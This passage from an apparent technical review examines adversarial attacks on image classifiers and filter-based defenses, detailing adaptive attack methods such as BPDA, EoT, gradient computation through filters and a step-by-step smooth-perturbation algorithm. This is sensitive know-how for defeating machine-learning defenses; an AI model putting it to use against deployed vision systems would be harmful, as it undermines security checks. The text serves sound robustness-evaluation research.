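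Berdibekov found that the median filter helped only in front of the adversarially trained models. On an ordinary classifier, a strengthened Carlini-Wagner attack with a budget of 16 levels succeeded about as often with the filter as without it. Plausibly, the filter weakens the perturbation without removing it, and an adversarially trained classifier can tolerate what is left.

Liao and colleagues list the final scores, which reflect accuracy across all the competitors' attacks. Berdibekov's median-filter entry scored 0.912, and their winning denoiser scored 0.953. A single adversarially trained model without a filter scored 0.773. The difference between 0.773 and 0.912 overstates the filter's contribution, because Berdibekov also combined several models.

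Two programs that both offer a "2-by-2 median" can give quite different protection, because a 2-by-2 window has four values and no single middle one. If a checkerboard raises and lowers alternate pixels of a flat patch by 8 levels, every window contains two raised and two lowered pixels. Software that averages the two middle values removes the checkerboard completely, while software that takes the higher one makes the whole patch 8 levels too bright.

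Berdibekov also reports that the filter did no harm on clean pictures. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a median filter of the same size lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than five points. The results probably differ because 2 pixels is a much larger share of a picture 32 pixels wide than of an ImageNet photograph. Feng and colleagues accordingly set their kernel sizes as a share of the picture's width.

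An operator can also train the classifier on filtered pictures, so that it learns to rely on what the filter leaves. When Feng and colleagues put their blur and color reduction in front of a classifier trained on ordinary satellite photographs, clean accuracy was 54.1 percent. Training the classifier on the processed photographs raised it to 92.1 percent. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy from 78.5 to 91.1 percent. An operator who retrains the classifier may thus lose little clean accuracy even with a strict filter.

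Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, also trained their classifiers behind a filter, which they modeled on the eye. Gap junctions are electrical connections between neighboring cells in the retina. The filter assigns one simulated cell to each pixel, whose voltage V changes according to

c · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + g Σⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

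Here Iᵢ is the current from the light at pixel i, and c is the cell's capacitance. The first term on the right describes the voltage leaking back toward a resting level E_L at a rate set by g_L. The sum describes current flowing between neighboring cells at a rate set by the conductance g. Yue and colleagues simulate 300 milliseconds for each picture, keep each cell's largest voltage and pass the result to the classifier.

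The retinal filter's conductance g is the same everywhere, whereas in Perona and Malik's anisotropic diffusion it falls at edges. The retinal filter is therefore closer to a plain blur than to an edge-preserving filter, and it works only if the classifier can still recognize images with softened outlines.

With the retinal filter, three standard classifiers kept 56.0 to 70.9 percent accuracy under FGSM and 43.6 to 68.4 percent under PGD. With JPEG compression or reduced bit depth, accuracy fell to about 20 percent under FGSM and 10 percent under PGD. Training on images with random black and white pixels raised accuracy with the retinal filter by about 20 points on average, but didn't help the other two methods.

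These results need some caution because, after the extra training, two of the three classifiers did better under PGD than under FGSM (83.1 against 75.7 percent in one case). PGD should have been the stronger attack if both had the same budget. The usual explanation when it is weaker is gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer lead the attacker to effective perturbations, though such perturbations may well exist. Yue and colleagues report that the advantage disappeared when they rewrote the filter as network layers and let gradients pass through it during training.

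### Small networks on cameras and phones

Many cameras and phones classify pictures on the device itself, which is called edge computing (the term is unrelated to edges in images). These devices use compact networks, and a filter that takes little compute and requires no retraining would suit them well.

In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested six such defenses, modeled on those of Guo and colleagues: Gaussian blur, a median filter, JPEG compression, reduced bit depth, shrinking and re-enlarging, and a combination of blur and JPEG. They did not test a bilateral or guided filter. They applied FGSM to 500 pictures that all three classifiers had labeled correctly, and counted how many labels each defense restored. The smallest budget was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, about an eighth of one brightness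 level.

| Classifier | Type | Best defense at the smallest budget | 5-by-5 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 52.2% (4-bit color) | 22.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | Compact | 26.0% (blur and JPEG) | 13.2% |
| EfficientNetB0 | Compact | 0.6% (blur or JPEG) | 0.0% |

At larger budgets, every defense restored less than 9 percent of the labels on MobileNetV2. Mukta and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of compact networks, which save computation by processing each channel separately and mixing the channels afterward, whereas a standard network combines all its channels at each neighborhood. They suggest that this design makes the perturbation line up more closely with the direction in which the classifier is vulnerable, so the perturbation still works when weakened. This is a hypothesis, since they tested only three classifiers and one attack.

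The near-zero result for EfficientNetB0 may have a simpler cause. The attacked pictures for this network had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely two pictures match, of 4.56 decibels at every budget. That implies a typical error of about 59 percent of the full brightness range, far more than an attack of an eighth of a level can cause. Mukta and colleagues attributed the score to the network's internal scaling of its input and left it out of their comparison of picture quality. But if a scaling mismatch also affected the pictures that the classifier received, it would have damaged them far more than the attack did, and no filter could have restored the labels. This would also explain why recovery stayed near zero at every budget.

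Some of the failures probably come from the filters rather than from leftover noise. On clean pictures, the 5-by-5 median filter lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy from 100 to 55.2 percent. For the other two networks, Mukta and colleagues found no significant link between how closely a filtered picture matched the original and how often the network recovered the original label. This fits Liao and colleagues' finding that pixel error is a poor guide to how well a defense works.

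### Comparing predictions before and after filtering

A filter that can't restore the right label may still help detect an adversarial picture. Xu and colleagues proposed this use in *Feature Squeezing*. The classifier labels each picture before and after filtering. Filtering should hardly change its answer for a clean picture, so if the answer changes a lot, the system rejects the picture as adversarial.

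Mukta and colleagues write the rule as

δ = ‖p(x) − p(d(x))‖₁ > τ

where p(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to each label, d(x) is the filtered picture and τ is a threshold. The distance δ adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities. For example, if a classifier gives "truck", "car" and "ship" probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 before filtering and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 afterward, δ is 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.05, or 1.40. The largest possible value is 2.

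Detection is easier than recovery because the filter only has to change the attacker's label, not restore the correct one. In Dang and Matsui's photographs, the 5-by-5 median removed the attacker's label, "street sign", even where it could not restore the correct label, "keyboard". If the filter is too weak, the attacker's label survives and the attack goes undetected, while a strong filter changes the labels of clean pictures and causes false alarms. Dang and Matsui add that choosing the threshold for a particular set of pictures is not straightforward.

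Mukta and colleagues propose using filters to detect attacks on compact networks, where they found that filtering fails to recover the correct answers. On EfficientNetB0, filtering lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8 to 45 points, depending on the filter, but corrected almost none of the answers for attacked pictures. They conclude that filtering changes the classifier's answers for clean pictures and leaves its answers for attacked ones largely unchanged, and they treat this difference as a signal for detection.

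The conclusion contradicts Mukta and colleagues' rule, which flags pictures whose answers change. If the answers change for clean pictures and stay the same for attacked ones, the rule would reject the clean pictures and accept the attacked ones. The evidence also doesn't show that the answers for attacked pictures stayed the same, because a picture can move from one wrong label to another without counting as restored. They report no detection rates or false-alarm rates and leave the choice of threshold to future work.

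They describe the extra computation as negligible because the filters they timed take less than a millisecond per picture. But the comparison also requires running the classifier a second time, which took between 390 and 844 milliseconds on their hardware. Detection would roughly double the time per picture, a serious slowdown on a small device.

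## Attacks that compute gradients through the filter

Most of the results so far come from attacks computed without the filter. An attacker who knows the filter can treat it as the first layer of the network, as Carlini and Wagner did with a 3-by-3 blur. The same method applies to guided, bilateral and median filters, and researchers have extended it to randomized filters and filters with no usable gradient.

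### The filter as the first layer

Call the filter g and the classifier f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). The attacker needs the gradient of the loss J with respect to the unfiltered image x, and the chain rule of calculus gives it:

∇ₓ J(f(g(x)), y) = Gᵀu

Here u is the gradient with respect to the filtered image, computed from the classifier in the usual way. G is the filter's Jacobian, a grid of numbers whose entry in row i and column j is the change in output pixel i per unit change in input pixel j. Multiplying u by Gᵀ, which is G with its rows and columns exchanged, passes the gradient back through the filter. The result at each input pixel is the sum of the gradients at all the output pixels it influences, weighted by how strongly it influences them. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, G would have about 23 billion entries, but the attacker never has to write it out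 because standard neural-network software computes Gᵀu directly from the filter's code.

For example, suppose a blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's, and u alternates between 1.2 and −0.8. An attacker unaware of the blur raises and lowers alternate pixels by ε, and the blur cancels this pattern completely. The gradient through the blur is 0.2 at every pixel, so an attacker who uses it brightens every pixel by ε, and the blur leaves that change intact. This raises the loss by about 0.2ε per pixel, compared with 1.0ε for the best attack on the classifier without the blur. The blur makes the attack five times weaker, but testing only the unaware attack would make the protection look complete.

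### Gradients through guided, bilateral and median filters

Every operation in the guided filter has a derivative, and the network layer that Wu and colleagues built supplies it ready-made. For a self-guided filter and a single window of n pixels, the Jacobian is

∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ = a·[i = j] + (1 − a)/n + 2λ(pᵢ − μ)(pⱼ − μ) / (n(σ² + λ)²)

where [i = j] is 1 if the two pixels are the same and 0 otherwise. The filter passes a share a of the gradient straight back to the same pixel and spreads the remaining 1 − a evenly over the window. On a flat patch, a is close to 0 and the attacker receives a locally averaged gradient, as with a blur. At a strong outline, a is close to 1 and the gradient comes back almost unchanged.

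The last term appears because the slope a depends on the image. Raising the contrast in a window raises its variance, which raises the slope. For a change that stretches the window's existing contrast, the terms add up to a(3 − 2a), which is more than 1 whenever a is between 0.5 and 1. In a window centered on an outline where pixel values go from 0.25 to 0.75, with λ = 0.01, the sum is 1.10, so the filter enlarges a small increase in contrast by 10 percent. An attacker can find such changes by following the gradient, without knowing about this effect in advance.

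The bilateral filter is also differentiable. The derivative of an output pixel with respect to the input pixel at the same position is

∂qᵢ/∂pᵢ = 1/Wᵢ + Vᵢ/σᵣ²

where Wᵢ is the sum of the weights, as before, and Vᵢ is the weighted variance of the pixel values in the window. The 1/Wᵢ is the pixel's own share of the average. The other term is there because changing a pixel also changes which neighbors count as similar to it. Beside the 40-level outline in the earlier example, 1/Wᵢ is about 0.02 and Vᵢ/σᵣ² is about 0.38, so the pixel acts on the output mainly through the weights. This is how the filter came to amplify an attack on that outline. Across a strong outline, the weights are close to zero and almost no gradient passes from one side to the other.

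A median filter outputs one of its input values, so its derivative is 1 for the selected pixel and 0 for every other pixel in the window. Because windows overlap, each pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients from all the windows in which it is the median, or zero if there are none. Guo and colleagues judged median filtering a weak defense because an attacker can pass gradients through it.

The gradient through a median filter goes out of date quickly. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) illustrates this with three pixels of value 1, 2 and 3. The gradient is nonzero only for the pixel of value 2. Raising that pixel to 3 raises the median to 3, but raising it further has no effect, because the median is then the pixel that was already 3. PGD still works fairly well because it recomputes the gradient after every small step, but attacks that search a long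 way in one fixed direction tend to get stuck.

### What it costs to get a change through

For small perturbations, the filter turns a change δ in its input into a change of about Gδ in its output. To deliver a chosen change d to the classifier, the attacker therefore needs roughly

δ ≈ G⁻¹d

If the filter keeps a quarter of some pattern, the attacker has to make that pattern four times as strong to compensate. Patterns that pass through in full, such as a constant shift, need no strengthening. If the filter removes a pattern completely, G has no inverse for it, and no small perturbation can produce it in the filtered image.

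When the filter adapts to the image, this estimate can overstate how large a perturbation the attacker needs. With λ = 0.01, the guided filter keeps 9 percent of an 8-level checkerboard on a flat patch, so the estimate for delivering 8 levels to the classifier is a checkerboard of about 89 levels. About 20 levels are enough, because a stronger checkerboard has a higher variance and the filter lets a larger share of it through. Both figures are well over a budget of 8 levels.

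But an attacker can usually use any change that raises the loss enough. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best small perturbation raises the loss by ε‖u‖ without the filter and by ε‖Gᵀu‖ with it. If a filter removes some patterns completely and passes the rest in full, and half of u's squared length lies in the patterns that pass, then ‖Gᵀu‖ is √0.5, or 71 percent, of ‖u‖. The attacker then needs a perturbation 1.4 times as large to raise the loss by the same amount. If only a tenth of the squared length passes, the perturbation must be 3.2 times as large.

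In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with an average L2 perturbation of 0.214, less than half the usual budget of 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a filter would have to block about 82 percent of the gradient's squared length to raise that average to 0.5.

### Stand-ins for missing gradients

Some filters have no useful gradient. For instance, rounding colors to a few levels gives a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gets around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter on the forward pass, but replaces its derivative with that of a simpler function on the backward pass.

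The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and applies it to the unfiltered one:

∇ₓ J(f(g(x)), y) ≈ u

Athalye and colleagues justify this by noting that a denoising filter is meant to return nearly the same picture, so g(x) ≈ x. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors largely average out over many steps. The forward pass still needs the real filter. When they used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defense and failed completely against another.

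The identity can be a poor stand-in for a filter that barely changes the photograph, because the attack depends on how the filter changes the perturbation. A small step along u changes the loss in proportion to uᵀGu. In the blurred row of pixels above, FGSM with the identity stand-in produces exactly the alternating pattern that the blur cancels. A plain average of three pixels is worse, since it reverses the sign of such a pattern and shrinks it to a third, so the attacker's step moves the loss in the wrong direction. The identity is therefore a good stand-in for rounding or light smoothing but a doubtful one for a strong filter.

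In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how large the difference can be. They trained a network to remove adversarial noise from handwritten digits and attacked it with PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. With gradients computed through the whole denoiser, 40 steps raised the error rate to 58.5 percent. With the identity stand-in, the error rate reached only 24.7 percent, and 100 steps did no better than 40. Testing with only the identity would therefore have missed more than half of the errors, even though the full-gradient attack had the harder task of producing a chosen wrong label.

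*Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018) compared two such attacks on several denoising filters. One was BPDA. The other, which the paper calls a filtered gradient attack, filters the gradient itself, so the perturbation contains only patterns that the defense retains. JPEG compression held up best under both. But the attacks used FGSM's single step, whereas BPDA usually needs many steps for its errors to average out, so the ranking is weak evidence of how JPEG would do against an iterative attack.

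To attack a median filter, Gao and colleagues replace it with a weighted average of the window's values, excluding the extremes. This average has a smooth gradient with respect to several pixels at once, so the attack no longer stalls when the pixels' values change order.

When a defense processes an image many times, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or explode as it passes back through the long chain of steps. BPDA avoids this by computing the gradient through a single stand-in for the whole chain. Athalye and colleagues applied it to PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image toward a more probable one. Their attack lowered PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46 percent to 9 percent at an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8 levels.

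### Averaging over random filters

If the filter is random, a gradient computed from one run fits only that run. The next time the system processes the image, it may blur it differently. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over many runs:

∇ₓ E[J(f(g_r(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σₖ ∇ₓ J(f(g_rₖ(x)), y)

Here r stands for the random choices, E for the average over them, and r₁ to rₙ for n separate draws. The attacker needs to know how the defender draws r, but not which draw the defender will use. The sampling error is proportional to 1/√n, so using ten draws instead of one cuts it to about a third but takes ten times the computation.

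Athalye and colleagues examined a defense that resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and padded it at random. Its developers had tested it with an attack that fitted perturbations to a small fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8 percent. They thought it computationally impossible to cover many more patterns. Athalye and colleagues used EoT to reduce accuracy to zero at a perturbation budget of 0.031, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

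In *GraCIAS*, Shukla, Turaga and Anand (2020) randomize the filter itself. Their defense blurs the image with a random number of kernels whose weights are also random, then rebuilds it from the main patterns that the blurred copies share, keeping a random amount of detail. They argue that random kernels are harder to approximate than a Gaussian blur, which has only a few settings. But these kernels average to a uniform blur, so much of the randomness in that step is variation around a filter the attacker can write down. The rebuilding step is more complicated, and an attacker would have to average gradients through the whole procedure.

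Xu and colleagues tested a simple version of this attack on their own defense, which turned each pixel black or white using a threshold that varied at random. The attacker optimized against three thresholds at once. The attack succeeded on 46.5 percent of images when any wrong label counted as success, but the average L2 size of the perturbations rose to 3.63, from 2.80 for their attack without averaging over thresholds, and many of the resulting images were unrecognizable. A better attack might need smaller perturbations, because three thresholds are very few samples and rounding has no useful gradient.

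### Published defenses under attack

Guo and colleagues expected randomness and missing gradients to protect their two best defenses. The total variation defense drops half of the pixels at random, then searches for an image with little total variation that matches the remaining pixels. The other defense, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from a database of a million 5-by-5-pixel patches of clean photographs, and can pick at random among the ten closest matches.

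Attack strength here is the L2 size of the perturbation divided by the L2 size of the image. The attacker knew the classifier but not the filter. At a strength of 0.06, the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on images processed with total variation minimization from 66.3 percent on clean images to 48.4 percent.

Athalye and colleagues attacked both defenses with EoT and BPDA combined, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a randomly chosen wrong label for each. At a relative size of 0.01, where the strongest of the defenses had kept accuracy above 60 percent, their attack produced the chosen label every time and accuracy fell to zero. In a picture of medium brightness, a perturbation of that size typically changes a pixel value by little more than one level out of 255. They note in a footnote that quilting might be more robust against an attacker who doesn't know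 exactly how it works.

Athalye and colleagues studied the defenses in nine papers from a single 2018 conference, including these two defenses. Seven of the nine papers relied on spoiling the attacker's gradients. Athalye and colleagues' attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, but couldn't lower the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for adversarial training.

He, Wei and colleagues had asked a year earlier whether several weak defenses might add up to a strong one. They took the feature squeezing of Xu and colleagues, which combines a median filter with reduced color depth, and attacked each part and then the combination. They used up to 100 images from each of two collections, and their attacks succeeded on every image in the experiments below. The table shows the average L2 perturbation they needed, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

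| Defense | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter (3 by 3 for digits, 2 by 2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Reduced color depth (1 bit for digits, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, used to detect attacks | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gave no protection by this measure when the attack included it in the network and optimized through it. A 5-by-5 median made digits easier to attack, with an average of only 0.612, perhaps because it wears away the thin strokes that distinguish one digit from another.

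The combined detector compares the classifier's outputs for the original, smoothed and color-reduced images. On CIFAR-10, these outputs differed less for attacked images than for clean ones, with an average score of 0.168 against 0.225, so no threshold could have caught most attacked images without rejecting many clean ones.

The combined defense forced the attacker to use a perturbation about three times as large on both collections. On digits, the perturbation had a size of 4.76, equivalent to turning about 23 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white, though He, Wei and colleagues call it very small. Xu and colleagues described images with changes of similar size as suspicious-looking. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation is only slightly above the standard budget.

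The CIFAR-10 figure for color depth alone is probably too high. An image that fools the combined detector must get nearly the same answer with and without color reduction, so it would usually fool the color-reduced classifier too. Fooling the combined detector took a perturbation of only 0.601. The attack on color depth alone had no gradient through the rounding and relied on coming across images that still fooled the classifier after rounding. The difference between the two figures suggests that this attack often missed smaller perturbations.

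He, Wei and colleagues also combined three detectors that different teams had designed. This raised the required perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another 18 to 96 percent of the time, which may explain why the combination added so little.

### Attacks through a median filter on larger pictures

Attackers can exploit a filter even when they see only the final label. Gao and colleagues studied systems that shrink large pictures before classifying them. Common shrinking methods use only some of the original pixels, so an attacker can hide one picture inside another by changing just those pixels. *Adversarial Preprocessing* had identified the cause of this weakness and proposed cleaning pictures with a median filter before shrinking them.

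The median filter stops attackers from hiding a complete second picture, because they would have to move the median a long way, which requires changing many of the pixels in the window. An adversarial perturbation moves the median slightly, past only a few other values, so the attacker can still succeed by changing a small part of the window.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 672 by 672 pixels, which the system shrank to 224 by 224 for a ResNet-50 classifier. The attacker first worked out the shrinking method and the filter, then estimated the classifier's gradient from the labels it returned. With 20,000 queries per picture and an L2 budget of 3 on the large picture, one attack had these success rates:

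| Target | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone, at the equivalent budget of 1 | 53% |
| Shrinking and classifier | 90% |
| Median filter, shrinking and classifier; ordinary gradient estimate | 34% |
| Median filter, shrinking and classifier; trimmed-average stand-in | 67% |

With the ordinary gradient estimate, the median filter seems to make the system safer than the classifier alone. The better estimate nearly doubles the attack's success rate, which shows that the filter removed only part of the vulnerability that shrinking the image had added. A second attack's success rate rose similarly, from 34.4 to 59.4 percent.

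Gao and colleagues could not get the same advantage against a filter that replaces each pixel with a randomly chosen one from its window. On average, this filter gives every pixel in the window equal weight, so the attacker can no longer target a few influential pixels. This removes the extra weakness that shrinking the image adds, but the classifier itself is as vulnerable as before.

### Signs of gradient masking

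Gradient masking hides adversarial examples without removing them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three forms: gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that vary at random, and gradients that vanish or explode over many steps. Even a fully differentiable filter can mask gradients if following its gradient doesn't lead to a high loss.

Athalye and colleagues list five test results that suggest masking:

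| Test result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack should be able to find anything the single step finds |
| An attack without access to the model beats one with full access | Full access includes everything the other attacker has |
| An unlimited budget doesn't give 100 percent success | The attacker could replace the image with a completely different one |
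| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Gradients should lead to them more easily |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed |

One defense they examined replaced each color value with a string of zeros and ones and added adversarial training. Its developers reported 80 percent accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model. Adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67 percent, which should have warned the developers that their full-access attack was too weak. BPDA lowered it to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieves on its own.

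### The bilateral filter as a network layer

Ratzlaff and Li made a serious attempt to test a bilateral filter against an informed attacker. Their BFNet places a differentiable version of the filter in front of a classifier, so that the attacker can compute gradients through both. For ImageNet, they kept the classifier's original weights and used 1,000 random pictures. They compared FGSM with a ten-step version that adds momentum, meaning that each step also carries over part of the previous direction. These are the success rates against BFNet, with the budget on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1:

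| Budget | Inception V3, FGSM | Inception V3, ten steps | Inception-ResNet V2, FGSM | Inception-ResNet V2, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.2% | 21.0% | 42.6% | 59.0% |
| 0.15 | 36.6% | 30.1% | 55.4% | 38.6% |
| 0.3 | 46.6% | 42.2% | 75.4% | 59.4% |
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 52.4% | 91.0% | 74.6% |
| 0.75 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 99.6% | 80.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 91.8% |

On Inception V3, the one-step attack fools the classifier more often than the ten-step attack at every budget. At a budget of 1.0, the one-step attack succeeds on 99.8 percent of pictures and the ten-step attack on 70.8 percent. A budget of 1.0 is half the full brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture uniform gray. The filter leaves uniform gray unchanged, and the classifier gives it a single label, so turning pictures gray fools the classifier on all but the few that already had that label. Adversarial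 examples therefore exist for nearly all of the 29 percent of pictures on which the ten-step attack failed.

The results for Inception-ResNet V2 show another of the warning signs. The success rate of the ten-step attack falls from 59.0 to 38.6 percent when the budget rises from 0.1 to 0.15, a drop far too large to be chance with 1,000 pictures.

It is less clear how much of this the filter causes. The range weights change as the attack proceeds, so a direction that works for a small step may stop working over a longer one. Ten steps may also have been too few, or the steps too long. The unfiltered results don't settle which explanation is right, because Ratzlaff and Li list the same six success rates for the ten-step attack on Inception V3 and for FGSM on Inception-ResNet V2, which looks like a copying error. Whatever the cause, the attack missed adversarial examples that existed, so its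 low success rates at smaller budgets can't show that BFNet is robust.

Ratzlaff and Li also measured how large a perturbation DeepFool and L-BFGS needed without a fixed budget. For Inception V3, the filter raised DeepFool's average perturbation from 0.43 to 148.29 in L2 and from 0.015 to 0.621 in L∞. The perturbations were easy to see, which Ratzlaff and Li took as evidence that the model was very robust.

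A large perturbation from an attack like DeepFool shows only that the attack didn't find a smaller one. The paper's results show that smaller ones existed. L-BFGS fooled the same filtered network with an average L2 perturbation of 90.52. FGSM fooled it on 63.2 percent of pictures with an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is below DeepFool's average.

DeepFool's poor results may come from how it sets its step size. It assumes that the classifier's scores change linearly, and divides the gap between two scores by the length of the gradient. If a filter shrinks the gradient to a tenth, the step becomes ten times as long, and the scores may not stay linear over that distance. DeepFool also stops once the label changes, without searching for a smaller change to the image. Stalder and colleagues later measured 1.0 percent robust accuracy for a small CIFAR-10 network behind a bilateral filter, which also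 suggests that better attacks would have been far more effective against BFNet.

### How to test a filter

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with some test against an adaptive attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen of these defenses, all from leading machine-learning conferences, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Their attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to about the level of an undefended model. The original tests had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and that a simple attack on the right target usually works better than a complicated one.

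They advise attacking the complete system, including any preprocessing, whenever possible. For a guided or bilateral filter, this means starting with the true gradient and then trying substitutes, since Athalye and colleagues point out that BPDA can give a more useful gradient even when the true one exists. For a random filter, the tester should increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. The same applies to the number of steps in any iterative attack. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, compared with BFNet's ten. They see no point in limiting the attacker's computing time, since taking longer to break does not make a defense more robust.

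When the loss is hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues also recommend attacks that don't use gradients. These can expose gradient masking in a median filter or in a filter that runs for many iterations. As in AutoAttack, an image should count as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, averaging their results gives 50 percent accuracy, but accuracy against both attacks together is zero.

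Yue and colleagues' retinal filter has only one adjustable setting, which they present as an advantage. Having only one setting also makes the filter easier to attack when that setting is secret, because the attacker can average gradients over several plausible values, as with a random filter.

The perturbation budget has to apply to the picture before filtering, since that is what the attacker controls, and the tester should raise it far enough to check that the attack's success rate approaches 100 percent. The tester should also run the same attacks, tuned with equal care, against the classifier without the filter. If the defense combines a filter with adversarial training, the tester should compare it with an adversarially trained classifier alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training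 was too weak to find the adversarial examples that mattered.

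## Perturbations shaped to survive filtering

An attacker can get past a filter without computing gradients through it. Edge-preserving filters let more of a perturbation through at outlines, in texture and in broad, gradual shifts of brightness, so the attacker can concentrate the perturbation there. The attacker can also make the perturbation so strong that what remains after filtering still fools the classifier. For most of these attacks, the attacker doesn't need to know which filter the defender uses, whereas BPDA runs the real filter at every step. But researchers designed many of these attacks to hide the change from people rather than to beat filters, and tested only some of them against a filter.

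### Making the perturbation stronger

*No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!* (Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to make adversarial noise that a filter does not remove. It proposes a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs, made of adversarial pictures, which people can recognize but classifiers mislabel. A program could defeat ordinary adversarial noise by filtering the picture first. Osadchy and colleagues therefore added noise, applied a median filter and classified the result, and kept adding noise until the classifier mislabeled the filtered picture too. The method does not need the filter's gradient, because it only checks the label after filtering. The noise is certain to work only against the filter used in that check, and another filter might still remove it. The noise in a CAPTCHA can also be visible, since people only have to recognize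 the object.

An attacker can also raise the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Sharma and Chen (2018) did this in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* to get past the detector of Xu and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, the detector applied three filters (a 2-by-2 median, non-local means and a reduction to 5 bits of color depth) and used the largest change that any of them caused in the classifier's output. Its threshold rejects at most 5 percent of clean images. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that, against attacks of ordinary strength, such detectors were 98.80 percent accurate on handwritten digits and 87.50 percent accurate on CIFAR-10.

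Sharma and Chen attacked 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, accepting any wrong label. The sizes are averages over the successful pictures:

| Confidence | Attack success | L2 size | Largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 8 levels |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 19 levels |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 33 levels |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 62 levels |

The attack became reliable only with perturbations well above the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Forcing the classifier's least likely label was harder. This succeeded on 6 percent of pictures at a confidence of 30 and on 94 percent at 50, where the perturbations had an average size of 2.13. FGSM repeated in small steps also reached 100 percent when any wrong label counted, with changes of up to about 18 levels.

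Sharma and Chen also tried EAD, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that penalizes the sum of the absolute changes as well as their L2 size. On CIFAR-10, EAD succeeded more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack at a confidence of 10 (46 against 32 percent), equally often at 30 and slightly less often at 50, although the paper describes EAD as better in all cases.

An attacker who knows the filters can succeed with a much smaller change. He, Wei and colleagues needed a change of 0.601 against a similar CIFAR-10 detector, less than half of what Sharma and Chen needed for 96 percent success. However, the two detectors used different color depths, and only the one Sharma and Chen attacked included non-local means.

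Sharma and Chen call the distortion minimal, but they judged it from sample pictures and did not ask viewers. Their description is hard to reconcile with the results on digits, where EAD reached 95 percent success at a confidence of 30 but changed the most-altered pixel in each digit by an average of 96 percent of the full range. Xu and colleagues report that an adaptive attack on digits succeeded at most 1 percent of the time when they limited it to 30 percent of the range per pixel, a common limit. This is compatible with EAD's high success rate, because the successful EAD attacks far exceeded that limit.

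### Making the perturbation as smooth as the picture

An attacker can also avoid the kind of noise that filters remove. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, designed perturbations that are smooth wherever the picture is smooth but can be rough in texture and jump at outlines. Their aim was to make the change harder to see. The algorithm modifies the Carlini-Wagner attack:

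1. Link each pixel i to its nearest neighbors j. Give each link a weight wᵢⱼ that is large if the two pixels have similar colors.
2. Start with an unrestricted perturbation z, set to zero.
3. Smooth z into a second perturbation r, by finding the r that minimizes (β/2) Σ wᵢⱼ(r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ)² + (1 − β) Σ (rᵢ − zᵢ)². Here r̂ᵢ is rᵢ divided by the square root of the total weight of pixel i's links. Rescale the result so that a constant z would pass through unchanged.
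4. Add r to the picture x and calculate ‖r‖² + c · f(x + r), where f measures how far the correct label still leads.
5. Compute the gradient of this quantity with respect to z, adjust z to lower it, and return to step 3.
6. Repeat the search with other values of c and keep the smallest r that fools the classifier.

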